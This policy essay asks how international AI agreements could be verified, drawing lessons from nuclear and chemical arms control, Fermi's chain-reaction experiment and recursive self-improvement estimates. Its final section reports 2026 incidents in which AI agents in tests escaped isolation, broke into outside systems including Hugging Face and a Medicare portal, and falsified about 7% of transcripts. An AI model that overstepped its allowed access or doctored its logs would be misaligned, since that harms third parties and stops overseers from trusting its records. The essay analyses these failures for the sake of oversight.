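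Measurement error makes the quantity goal difficult as well. Suppose a plant processes 5,000 kg of plutonium a year, and its annual balance has a standard error of 0.5%, or 25 kg. If inspectors set the alarm so that an honest plant would trigger it 5% of the time, a loss of 8 kg, or one significant quantity, would trigger it only about 9% of the time. The loss would have to reach about 82 kg, or about ten significant quantities, to have a 95% chance of triggering the alarm.

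Balancing the books monthly would help detect a sudden theft. If the error shrank in proportion, to about 2 kg, a loss of 8 kg in one month would trigger the alarm 99% of the time. But a thief who took the same 8 kg in twelve equal monthly parts would still have only a 9% chance of triggering it in any given month. The IAEA calls the first case abrupt diversion and the second protracted diversion. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* revisits an older argument that safeguards should have to meet the detection goals even at large plants, partly for the system's credibility.

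Seals, cameras and inspections of the plant's design make up some of the difference. Even so, the IAEA says it can't provide absolute assurance, and it relies on the risk of early detection to deter states from diverting nuclear material.

Iraq exposed a more serious weakness in nuclear inspections. Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq and accounted for its declared material while Iraq ran a large secret program to enrich uranium, some of it at the same site the inspectors were visiting. Iraq's safeguards agreement covered all its nuclear material, but in practice the inspectors concentrated on what Iraq had declared. Similarly, an audit could account for every chip a company declares and miss another 100,000 that it rents abroad.

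The IAEA responded with a program to check that declarations were complete as well as correct. The program led in 1997 to the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to more places and more information, such as details about uranium mines. The agency now also works out the plausible routes each state could take to get material for a bomb, and looks for signs of each step. For a state with the protocol in force, it can conclude that all nuclear material remains in peaceful use, as it first did in 1999.

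The protocol applies only to states that accept it, and secret sites have remained hard to find. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts how an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. The IAEA then inspected and found Iran in violation. Informants and inspections complemented each other, since the informants knew where to look and the inspectors could establish what was there.

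### New START with and without inspections

New START, which took effect in February 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. It allowed each side 18 inspections a year. Ten were for sites with deployed weapons and eight for sites with only non-deployed ones, as the U.S. State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012) explains. START I had allowed 28, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* points out that one New START inspection could cover what had taken two under START I, and that Russia had fewer sites left to inspect.

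At a missile base, the host declared how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors chose one missile and counted. If 10% of a country's missiles carried extra warheads, ten random inspections would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one of them. If only 2% did, the chance would be 18%. A small quota of inspections would therefore probably catch large-scale cheating but miss small-scale cheating. The two countries could accept that because a few extra warheads would make no difference to forces as large as theirs.

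For bombers, the parties knowingly accepted an inaccurate warhead count. The treaty text, in a collection by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), counts each deployed heavy bomber as one warhead, though a bomber can carry many more. Bombers are easy to count, but their weapons may be in storage until the crew needs them.

By 2020 the United States and Russia had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 19,852 notifications under New START, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working*. Both then suspended inspections because of COVID-19. When the United States wanted to resume them in 2022, Russia refused. In February 2023, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty under Vladimir Putin, citing US support for Ukraine, but promised to stay within the treaty's limits.

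What happened next is the nearest thing to an experiment in the record. According to NTI's *The End of New START*, the United States detected no Russian breakout from the limits, but for three years in a row it couldn't confirm that Russia was keeping to the warhead limit. The U.S. State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025) says the United States didn't know Russia's totals because data and notifications were missing. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* quotes the department as saying that Russia "may have exceeded" the limit by a small number during 2024. Satellites could presumably still have revealed a large increase in silos or submarines, but not a few extra warheads inside existing missiles.

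The limits therefore seem to have held, more or less, for almost six years without inspections. That supports the view that agreements can work with little verification. But Russia was fighting an expensive war, the United States was still monitoring by satellite, and each side had learned a great deal about the other's forces from nine years of inspections. Two AI developers that had never allowed inspections would start without that knowledge.

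New START expired on February 5, 2026. Russia had offered to observe its limits for another year without verification. Donald Trump called this a good idea but apparently didn't respond formally before the deadline, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin discussed nuclear weapons in Shenzhen on November 19 and promised further dialogue but no new limits. *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* (Kang, 2026) reports that China, which has more than 600 warheads, still wants the United States and Russia to cut their arsenals of more than 5,000 each before it accepts any limit. A country that is behind in AI could object to a freeze for the same reason.

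### The inspections nobody asked for

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, appears to have the strongest inspection right of any treaty discussed here. If one member suspects another of a violation, it can request a challenge inspection by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The inspection can begin on 12 hours' notice, and the accused state has no right to refuse.

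No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection. Syria used chemical weapons after joining the convention in 2013, yet its accusers relied on other investigations. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states don't request challenge inspections when a great power backs the violator, as Russia backed Syria. A state may also worry that inspectors will find nothing and its accusation will look false. The threat of an inspection may still deter some cheating, but it didn't deter Syria.

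Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual patterns of compute use automatically trigger an AI inspection, so that no one has to make an accusation. Innocent failures would also trigger some inspections. That might be tolerable if the parties treated inspections as routine, but less so if each one made headlines.

The convention also has detailed rules on managed access. During a challenge inspection, the host can cover sensitive displays, remove documents, log off its computers, and delay access to the site for up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country. It is hard to clean a chemical plant of all traces in that time, but at a data center the computers are what the inspectors have come to see, and someone could delete the records in minutes. The idea of managed access applies to AI too, but these particular rules would defeat the purpose of an inspection unless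 secure logs already existed.

### Whether verification made the treaties hold

Under New START, the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear forces for nine years, and both complied. This doesn't show that the inspections caused the compliance, because states might agree only to limits they can verify and accept inspections only when they already intend to comply.

Suppose 20 governments consider a treaty with inspections. Twelve want to comply and sign it. The other eight would like to cheat but expect to get caught, so they stay out. The inspectors find no violations. They would also find none if all 20 signed and the inspections deterred the eight from cheating, or if all 20 had wanted to comply from the start. Inspections helped in the first two cases but not in the third, yet the record of compliance looks the same in all three.

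Researchers can't use the Uppsala database to separate these explanations, because it covers only agreements that states concluded. For *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements*, Sarah Kreps has assembled a dataset of all the arms control agreements proposed since 1945, signed or not. Researchers could use this dataset to look for proposals that failed because nobody could verify compliance, as the comprehensive test ban did in 1963. Identifying these cases would still be hard, because negotiators often blame verification for failures that have other causes.

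Comparing similar treaties gives limited evidence about the effect of verification. The biological and chemical weapons conventions ban comparable weapons and have most of the same members, but only the chemical convention has inspectors. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons program after signing the biological convention. Under the chemical convention, the United States and Russia destroyed tens of thousands of tons of declared weapons while inspectors watched. However, the chemical convention dates from after the Cold War, when both countries had more reason to get rid of such weapons, so inspections can't explain all of the difference.

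An agreement can also fail when verification works. After the United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, IAEA reports showed that Iran was still complying at first, as Wasil and colleagues describe. Iran began to exceed the limits as US sanctions tightened. Some of the Trump administration's objections were about matters the deal didn't cover, such as missiles, so better inspections wouldn't have resolved them. The Alva Myrdal Centre analysis of the database concludes that domestic politics is the binding constraint on agreements, including whether anyone at home will accept the burdens of keeping them.

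The arms control record shows most clearly that hostile states can accept useful inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union allowed them at their missile factories and bases while each aimed thousands of warheads at the other. The record gives only moderate support to the claim that verification is a precondition for coordination. Negotiators left underground tests out of the 1963 test ban when they couldn't agree on how to check for them, but New START's limits outlasted its inspections. The treaties where inspections clearly worked all covered things that inspectors could find, count or weigh.

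### Weapons and AI compared

*AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) argues that the differences between nuclear weapons and AI outweigh the similarities. The implications for verification depend on which differences are involved and on what an agreement limits.

| Feature | Weapons and nuclear material | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Countable objects | Silos, missiles, kilograms of plutonium | Chips and data centers, but not research ideas or copies of a model |
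| Physical signatures | Neutrons, fallout, seismic waves | Power use, heat and construction, which reveal little about what the chips are computing |
| Ease of copying | Each weapon needs its own material and manufacture | Anyone with the weights can copy a model in hours |
| Owners | Governments own the weapons; companies own many chemical and nuclear plants | Mostly private companies |
| Speed of change | Decades | 6 to 24 months, by Andersson Sundén and colleagues' estimate |
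| What the rule concerns | Usually possession of an object | Often conduct, such as how a company uses its chips |

Chips are the closest AI equivalent to the weapons that arms control treaties limit. Factories make them in known numbers, they fill large buildings, and a few countries have most of them. An AI agreement could use the treaties' declarations, serial numbers and random inspections almost unchanged. If it capped the number of chips, the parties would have to lower the cap as training became more efficient. Otherwise developers could train more capable models without exceeding it, much as the United States and the Soviet Union put more warheads on each missile under SALT's limit on launchers.

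Fujimoto and Benz object that arms control relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, while no comparable test can show in advance whether an AI system will cause harm. This is a serious problem for an agreement to stop development at a dangerous capability. It matters less for a cap on compute, because auditors only have to establish how many chips ran and what kind of work they did.

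Civilian uses complicate verification in both nuclear arms control and AI, though to different degrees. France reprocesses spent fuel for its power stations, although Klyman and Piliero describe reprocessing plutonium as a step with no peaceful purpose. The IAEA keeps accounts of nuclear material because the same plant can serve civilian and military purposes. It at least has a fixed set of materials to follow, while an auditor of AI research has to judge what a project was for.

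Late detection is far less useful for AI models than for nuclear material because models are so easy to copy. The IAEA has days or months to notice a theft because the thief still has to make a weapon, but someone who steals a model can run it almost at once. Limits on training leave more time, because a company that diverts chips must still train something with them. Negotiators could set a compute threshold for diverted chips, similar to the IAEA's "significant quantity" of 8 kg for plutonium. Unlike with plutonium, they would have to keep lowering it, because the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling.

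Private ownership is the least troubling difference. The OPCW has inspected commercial chemical plants for decades, so there is a precedent for admitting international inspectors to company property. Hiring inspectors may be harder. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at frontier AI companies.

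The pace of AI is a bigger obstacle to copying the treaties. The Additional Protocol came six years after the Gulf War, and developers could release several generations of models in that time. An AI agreement would have to let its inspectors change their methods without new ratification, which governments may be reluctant to allow.

Klyman and Piliero suggest rules about conduct instead of technology, since these can survive technical change. Their example is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on how their ships and aircraft should operate near each other, without limiting what ships either country could build. But a ship's crew knows immediately if another ship nearly rams them, while a rival wouldn't see an AI company cut short an agreed waiting period and start using its new model for research. To check compliance with the waiting period,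 the parties would need something more like the IAEA's seals and cameras, running from the day training ends until the wait is over.

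## The nuclear chain-reaction comparison and its limits

An AI company that cut short an agreed waiting period could use its new model to start on the next one sooner. People who worry about this kind of recursive self-improvement often compare it to a nuclear chain reaction. Some mean the first self-sustaining fission reaction, in Chicago in December 1942, while others mean the fear that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

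*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the Chicago reaction as a comparison for AI. Yudkowsky and Soares expect superhuman AI to kill everyone if anyone builds it with current methods. In a comment on the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, OpenAI researcher Alex Zhao wrote that the Manhattan Project, the US program that built the bomb, thought it might ignite the oxygen in the air but tested a bomb anyway, and that competition with China could push AI developers into similar risks. A reader's letter in The Washington Times in 2025 mixes the two stories by associating fears of a runaway catastrophe with the Chicago experiment. Garton Ash (2026), in *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*, refers instead to the bombing of Hiroshima, and doubts that even a disaster like that would bring governments together.

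### How the pile worked

When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, two or three new neutrons come out. Some escape, and other nuclei absorb some without splitting. The rest cause more fissions. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of fissions that each fission causes. One fission therefore leads to an average of kⁿ fissions in the nth generation.

| k | After 100 generations | After 1,000 generations |
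|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.0006 | 1.06 | 1.8 |
| 1.01 | 2.7 | about 21,000 |

A nuclear chain reaction dies out when k, the average number of new fissions each fission causes, is below 1, and grows while k stays above 1. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago stacked about 46 tonnes of uranium metal and oxide with 45,000 graphite blocks, which slow neutrons down and make them more likely to split uranium. Control rods covered in cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, kept k below 1. On December 2, 1942, Fermi had one rod pulled out far enough to bring k to about 1.0006. The reaction doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, growing by a factor of about 16,000 (2¹⁴).

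The first Chicago Pile-1 run ended at roughly half a watt, too little to light a bulb. In theory, another 28 minutes would have raised the power to 8 kilowatts, and 28 more to over 130 megawatts, in a pile that had no cooling system.

The pile's doubling time of two minutes was slow for a nuclear reaction because some of the neutrons from fission are delayed. At k = 1.0006, doubling takes about 1,155 generations. In a graphite pile, a neutron emitted at the moment of fission (a prompt neutron) causes the next fission within about a thousandth of a second. If all neutrons were prompt, the pile would have doubled in a little over a second and finished its 16,000-fold rise in about 16 seconds. But about 0.65% of the neutrons come from fragments of split nuclei, which release them after a delay of between a fraction of a second and a minute or so. These delayed neutrons raise the average generation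 time to about a tenth of a second, so 1,155 generations take about two minutes.

This works only while the reaction needs the delayed neutrons to grow. Once k exceeds about 1.0065, the prompt neutrons alone can sustain growth. At k = 1.02, the reaction would have doubled about twenty times a second, too fast for anyone to respond. Fermi raised k less than a tenth of the way from 1 to 1.0065.

### How Fermi knew where the threshold was

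Fermi could stop there because he had measured how close he was before he crossed. Uranium nuclei occasionally split without being hit, so even a pile with k below 1 always contains some neutrons. Each of these leads to k more, then k², and so on. The total is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k).

At k = 0.5, the pile multiplies its natural supply of neutrons by 2, at 0.9 by 10, and at 0.99 by 100. This multiplication rises too sharply near the threshold to extrapolate easily, but its reciprocal, 1 − k, falls steadily to zero. As the crew added layers, Fermi's team measured the neutrons, plotted the reciprocal (with a correction for the pile's changing size), and extended the line to predict which layer would bring k to 1. They had already measured the quality of their materials in about 30 smaller piles that couldn't sustain a reaction. By the night before the experiment, they knew the finished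 pile would start once they pulled out the rods.

Fermi then withdrew the last rod in steps. After each one, he correctly predicted where the neutron count would level off. Before the final step, he said the count would keep climbing. At one point an automatic safety rod dropped in because someone had set its trigger too low, and Fermi sent everyone to lunch. He had one man ready with an axe to cut the rope holding an emergency rod, and three others above the pile ready to pour a cadmium solution over it.

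### Whether the air would burn

Edward Teller raised the question about the atmosphere in 1942. A bomb might heat the air so much that nitrogen nuclei fused, releasing energy that heated the air around them and made more nitrogen fuse. (The concern was nitrogen, not the oxygen in Zhao's version.)

Emil Konopinski worked at Los Alamos on whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere. According to Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*, further calculations by Hans Bethe and Teller seemed to confirm his results and let the first bomb test, Trinity, go ahead in July 1945. Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the findings in 1946.

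Burning can spread only if hot air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses it. In air this hot, electrons come loose from their atoms and give off light, which carries energy away, whenever a nucleus deflects them. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller compared this loss with the gain from fusion across the whole range of temperatures. Where they were unsure, they chose the assumption that made a fire more likely. For example, they assumed that two nitrogen nuclei always fused if they collided hard enough to touch.

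Energy losses still exceeded gains at every temperature, by a factor of thousands at lower temperatures and about 1.6 in the worst case. The ratio of gain to loss, which plays much the same role here as k does in a pile, therefore never rose above about 0.63. No bomb under consideration could produce the temperature at which the margin was smallest. Reaching it would have taken a bomb with a volume of more than 1,000 cubic meters, and another form of energy loss would then have increased the margin, according to the passage quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

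The physicists had settled the question of whether the bomb could ignite the atmosphere before they tested it. The story that they hadn't survives partly because of jokes and a film. Fermi reportedly took bets before the Trinity test on whether the bomb would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world. The flash lasted so long that James Conant, a senior official who was watching, briefly thought the air had caught fire. In *Oppenheimer* (2023), the title character tells a general that the chance of destroying the world is "near zero."

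The three physicists allowed for a distant possibility that the air could burn in some way they hadn't modeled, and called for more work. Nuclear physicists have also made serious mistakes. The 1954 Castle Bravo test was about three times as powerful as they had predicted because they wrongly thought one form of lithium in the bomb wouldn't react.

The accurate history may support Zhao's worry about competition with China better than the false version does, though the worry doesn't depend on the history. The Manhattan Project was also a race, but its physicists could calculate whether the reaction would spread and check the answer under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. AI developers have no comparable calculation for a system that improves its successors.

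### What the comparison supports

A process can look harmless for a long time and then grow much faster than the people who started it can react. Fermi's crew added bricks to their pile for weeks with little visible effect. If they had waited for alarming behavior before installing the counters and the emergency rod, they would have been too late. This is a good argument for developing measurements of AI and a way to stop research before anyone is sure they are needed.

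The pile also shows that a check has to be fast compared with the process it monitors. In September 2026, 22 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, cited models in which AI progress becomes ten times faster within a year and a half of full automation. Qubit's *Kezelhetetlen intelligenciarobbanásra figyelmeztetnek a világ vezető AI-kutatói* (2026) reports that a year's progress at today's rate would then take about five weeks. An auditor who inspected a company's compute every 90 days could miss two and a half years' worth of progress between visits. The models may well be wrong, but an agreement with a fixed inspection schedule would depend on their being wrong.

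*AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) distinguishes the sudden change in a single nuclear pile from the sudden change in weapons. In 1940, nobody had made an explosive twice as powerful as TNT by weight. By 1945, the best was 4,500 times as powerful. That jump happened because nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones, with no reactions in between, and it had very little to do with critical mass. Grace sees no obvious equivalent in AI, so the abrupt arrival of the bomb is weak evidence that powerful AI will arrive abruptly.

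### AI has no agreed k

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, come closest to defining a k for AI research. They start with algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little compute it takes to train a model to a given standard. Better algorithms produce more capable models, which help researchers find still better algorithms, but researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. To see which effect is stronger, the paper examines how much the pace of new improvements changes when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1% while human labor and compute stay fixed. If the pace rises by more than 1%, the total elasticity is above 1 and growth keeps speeding up, which the paper calls self-sustaining acceleration.

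| Total elasticity | Growth rate after efficiency has risen tenfold |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 37% lower |
| 1 | Unchanged |
| 1.2 | 58% higher |

AI research with a total elasticity below 1 still makes progress, whereas the chain reaction in a nuclear pile with k below 1 dies out. The percentage rate of progress falls, but companies can make up for that by buying more chips. A model could therefore become dangerous without the elasticity ever reaching 1, so a pacing agreement can't treat that threshold as a safety limit the way Fermi could treat k = 1.

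To estimate which side of the threshold AI is on, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into a product of three numbers:

(return to research) × (increase in research effort per point of capability) × (points of capability gained from better algorithms) > 1.

The calculation measures capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.8 is one point ahead of Opus 4.7 on this index. The return to research is set at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year. Capability rises by about 6.5 points when efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7. The product of these two numbers and the proportional gain in research productivity from each extra point must exceed 1, so each point would have to make research at least 15% more productive (1/6.5 is about 0.15).

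Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. Anthropic's models had gained about 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero. Since 1.09¹⁶ is about 4, each point raised productivity by about 9%. The product is roughly 0.6, which suggests that the acceleration isn't yet self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, which would make the true product even lower.

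But this estimate is far less certain than Fermi's plot. Another estimate they list has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the same 9% would be above it. But research effort may be growing faster, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding with AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Averaging over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If the engineers had gone from twice as productive to four times as productive over just the last four points, each of those points would have raised productivity by about 19%.

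Even if the product passed 1, it might not stay above 1. Suppose a research task has two stages of 50 hours each, and AI makes one of them a hundred times faster. The task now takes 50.5 hours, so research is less than twice as fast, and speeding up the fast stage further can save at most another half hour. Cunningham and colleagues expect such bottlenecks to produce growth spurts that may stall, and list experimental compute, data and human judgment as possible causes. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* gives the example of negotiating for a collection of scientific papers that nobody has digitized, which AI may not be able to do for some time. It also notes that designing algorithms seemed a fairly safe human job until a Google DeepMind system began doing it.

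Others doubt that the word "recursion" should cause alarm by itself. They distinguish weak recursion, in which a technology helps people make more or better versions of it, from strong recursion, in which it plans and develops its successor on its own. Railroads, for example, carried the rails for more railroads, and programmers have long used software to write software. On this view, the evidence so far shows weak recursion. That evidence includes METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but people presumably specified most of those tasks. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, similarly report that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

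The distinction helps determine whether people are still in charge, but not where the threshold lies. Total elasticity could exceed 1 while people still set every goal, because the condition holds human labor fixed but doesn't require it to be zero. Conversely, AI might take over the whole process and still run into diminishing returns. A ban on strong recursion could therefore still allow a very fast race with people nominally in control.

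### Nobody else had to trust Fermi's counters

Fermi's team built the pile, read the instruments and decided when to stop. It had no agreement with another team and didn't have to prove anything to one. But it feared a rival in Germany, and the rush probably affected safety. The project had planned to use a building outside Chicago, but construction fell behind, so the team put the pile under the stands of a university stadium. Arthur Compton, who was in charge of the work, didn't ask the university's president for permission because he expected him to refuse.

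An AI agreement needs a way for companies to verify each other's compliance, which the pile experiment did not need. If everyone accepted a product of 0.95 for AI research and all the companies agreed to keep capability research to 5% of their compute, they would know that the situation was urgent but not whether a particular rival was using 5% or 15%. A company that thought a rival was cheating might even conclude from the 0.95 that it should hurry.

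Urgency didn't produce an agreement in the 1940s either. The Nation's *This AI Panic Is Nothing New* quotes the magazine's October 1945 judgment that "the immediate fears of a possible foe" had more political force than the more distant fear of atomic destruction. In 1946, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan, partly because of disagreements over inspection and punishment.

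Inspectors under the later nuclear treaties could mostly count or weigh what they were checking, and did not have to measure the multiplication factor k in another country's equipment. Klyman and Piliero add that reactors, fuel and centrifuges are relatively easy to notice when they cross a border.

One partial exception is the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions but has never entered into force. The United States interprets it as banning any test in which k rises above 1, while allowing experiments that stay below. In 2019, the head of a US intelligence agency said that Russia was probably not keeping to that standard, which Russia denied. A very small test may not shake the ground enough for foreign instruments to detect it. The two governments still can't settle whether Russia crossed the threshold, even though physicists on both sides know exactly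 what k means.

### What defenders of the comparison can answer

Yudkowsky and Soares have a good reply to the objection that nobody knows where AI's threshold is. They imagine people stacking warm bricks without understanding why the bricks are warm. One says it is safe to continue because scientists can't agree on how many bricks would cause an explosion. Another answers that this disagreement is a reason to stop. The same reasoning supports a wider safety margin for AI. But it doesn't establish how wide the margin should be, and a negotiating party that doubts a threshold is near will want a much smaller one.

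They also argue that Chicago Pile-1 was safe because Fermi understood it, even though it had almost none of the paperwork and inspectors that people now associate with safety. This should worry supporters of verification. If nobody had understood the pile, inspectors could have confirmed that only certified workers stacked the bricks, and it might still have melted. Similarly, six AI companies could comply perfectly with a compute cap and still be unsafe because the cap was set at the wrong level.

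Another reply is that an agreement could limit chips, the counterpart of Fermi's bricks, without trying to measure k. Klyman and Piliero, who are otherwise skeptical of nuclear analogies, accept that advanced chips are finite and that the United States and China control more than two thirds of the world's supply of compute. Limiting chips is probably the most practical use of the comparison. But the limit has to keep falling as algorithms improve, whereas the same bricks in the same arrangement always gave Fermi the same k. If efficiency triples every year, a training run at the compute limit could in two years do what now takes nine times as much compute.

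Defenders can also argue that a dangerous threshold makes cheating less attractive, because secrecy gains a team nothing if its own reactor melts down. If every developer believed this about AI, they would be in something close to an assurance game, and they might even help each other stop safely. Klyman and Piliero note that the United States shared with the Soviet Union its work on permissive action links, coded locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

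A reactor is useless much below k = 1. It produces steady power at k = 1, only 0.65% below the point where prompt neutrons alone can sustain the chain reaction. If AI research is similar, the most valuable position is just short of disaster, and each developer would be tempted to go a little closer than its rivals, believing it could stop in time.

Finally, people can develop the missing measurement tools. Cunningham and colleagues say that estimating their product, tracking it and extrapolating when it might cross 1 is arguably the most important measurement in the field. Fermi did essentially the same with his reciprocals. They ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and AI, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting of this kind from frontier labs.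 Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki and their coauthors would require standard reports to governments and independent auditors. Qubit reports that they also suggest stationing inspectors at the large AI companies, as the US nuclear regulator does at power plants, and developing ways to halt particular AI research jobs in data centers.

These proposals would give AI research something like Fermi's counters, but the companies themselves would read them. A company could misreport its number to avoid a pause or, as with the test results in *Coordinated Pausing*, to trigger one. Before the parties could base an agreement on a k for AI, each would have to let someone else check the records used to calculate it.

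## What the safeguard failures of 2026 show

A company can also misreport its records unintentionally, because it may not know what happened in its own data centers. In 2026 several developers thought a safeguard was working when it wasn't, and some took months to find out. These failures are a rough test of whether developers know when their own controls have operated.

| Case | It happened | The developer knew | The developer told those affected | The public learned | Who found it |
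|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 20 | July 16 from Hugging Face, which didn't know the source; July 21 from OpenAI | Hugging Face found the breach; OpenAI traced it to its own agents |
| OpenAI and the Australian Medicare portal | June 19 | By August 12 | September 10 | September 24, from the Australian government | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, first three cases | From April | July 24 | July 27, except one organization it hadn't reached by July 30 | July 30 | Anthropic |
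| Anthropic, fourth case | January | August | By September 9 | September 9 | Anthropic, while gathering records for an outside reviewer |
| Google | May | Not established | Not established | September, when Google confirmed it | Not established |

The Medicare dates are in Australian time; it was still June 18 in the United States when the agent got in. The delays are as follows.

| Case | From failure to discovery | From discovery to telling those affected | From then to the public |
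|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 days | Same day | 1 day |
| Medicare portal | 54 days | 29 days | 14 days |
| Anthropic, first three cases | 85 to 114 days for the earliest | 3 days | 3 days |
| Anthropic, fourth case | 6 to 8 months | 39 days at most | Not established |

For Google, only the total is known, somewhere between three and five months, so the case can't bear much weight.

In most of these cases, finding the failure took far longer than reporting it. The Medicare case is the only one where reporting was also slow. Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, complained about the delay between discovery and notification, which OpenAI attributed to "validating and investigating the facts," according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

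### What OpenAI knew, and who at OpenAI knew it

Hugging Face noticed the July breach before OpenAI did. It published a notice on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI discovered only three days later that its own agents were the intruders, because of a July 19 alert about different activity inside its own systems.

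OpenAI had earlier chances to find out. Forty-six days before the breach began, around May 26, an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission. On June 27, responders traced a monitoring alert to a cybersecurity test, but the on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the test. After a second alert on July 5, responders took the affected system offline and repaired it. Testing resumed on July 7, and agents were on the internet again early on July 8.

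OpenAI's timeline shows how a spot check can mislead. On July 6, after the repairs, three attempts to reach outside addresses failed. An inspector who looked that afternoon would have had decent evidence that the isolation worked, but less than two days later it did not.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some of these signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response, and writes that in early July the leaders in charge of incident response didn't grasp how significant the communication between agents was. Some employees had seen the isolation fail, but the people who would have vouched for it hadn't put the evidence together. An executive could therefore have sincerely signed a statement on June 30 that the tests were isolated, even though a colleague could have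 corrected it.

These dates rest largely on OpenAI's own account. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concentrates on how the agents behaved between July 7 and July 13. OpenAI set that scope, which excluded its own investigation and planned repairs. The work also did not include confirming the claims in OpenAI's report. OpenAI also hired CrowdStrike, a security company, to validate key findings.

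Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated. The changes they saw were small. Still, the finding matters for any agreement that relies on logs, because a company could hand over its complete records in good faith and some of them could be wrong even though no employee had altered them.

### Declaring a control in force in good faith

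Anthropic's cases are the clearest examples of honest error. A company called Irregular had built cybersecurity tests in which Claude had to break into fictional targets. Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open, and Claude got into the systems of real organizations. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither company knew about the open connection until Anthropic checked in July.

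Anthropic had nothing to gain from telling Claude something false about the connection, so it presumably believed what it said. The failures in January and April fell in different quarters. If an agreement had required developers to declare each quarter that their cybersecurity tests ran offline, Anthropic would have unknowingly filed two false declarations in a row.

Verification is therefore useful even among parties that trust each other completely, although the usual argument for it starts from the temptation to cheat. A company that doesn't know its control has failed will mislead its partners as much as one that switched the control off. Its partners may hold back, or carry on with dangerous work, because they are relying on a protection that isn't working.

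A developer's declaration that a control is in force is weak evidence if the developer would rarely notice a failure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 of 100 controls work and 20 have failed, and that developers notice and admit only 2 of the failures. They declare the other 98 controls in force, and each of those has an 82% chance of working, barely higher than the 80% chance before the declaration. If an outsider instead tested all 100 and caught 14 of the 20 failures, 86 would pass, and each of those would have a 93% chance of working.

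Honest errors also require better detection than cheating does, because a developer that thinks it is complying can't be deterred. In the earlier five-quarter example, a 12.5% chance of detection per quarter was enough to deter a party tempted by a small gain. At that rate, inspectors would take two years on average to find a persistent error.

Once someone finds that a control has failed, the other parties have to decide whether the failure was a mistake or cheating. A cheater would also claim not to have known, so dated records of who saw which warning would help to tell the two apart. OpenAI's failure would still be hard to classify, since its staff had seen signs of trouble for weeks. If the parties treated every failure as cheating and went back to racing, a company that discovered its own mistake would have a good reason to hide it.

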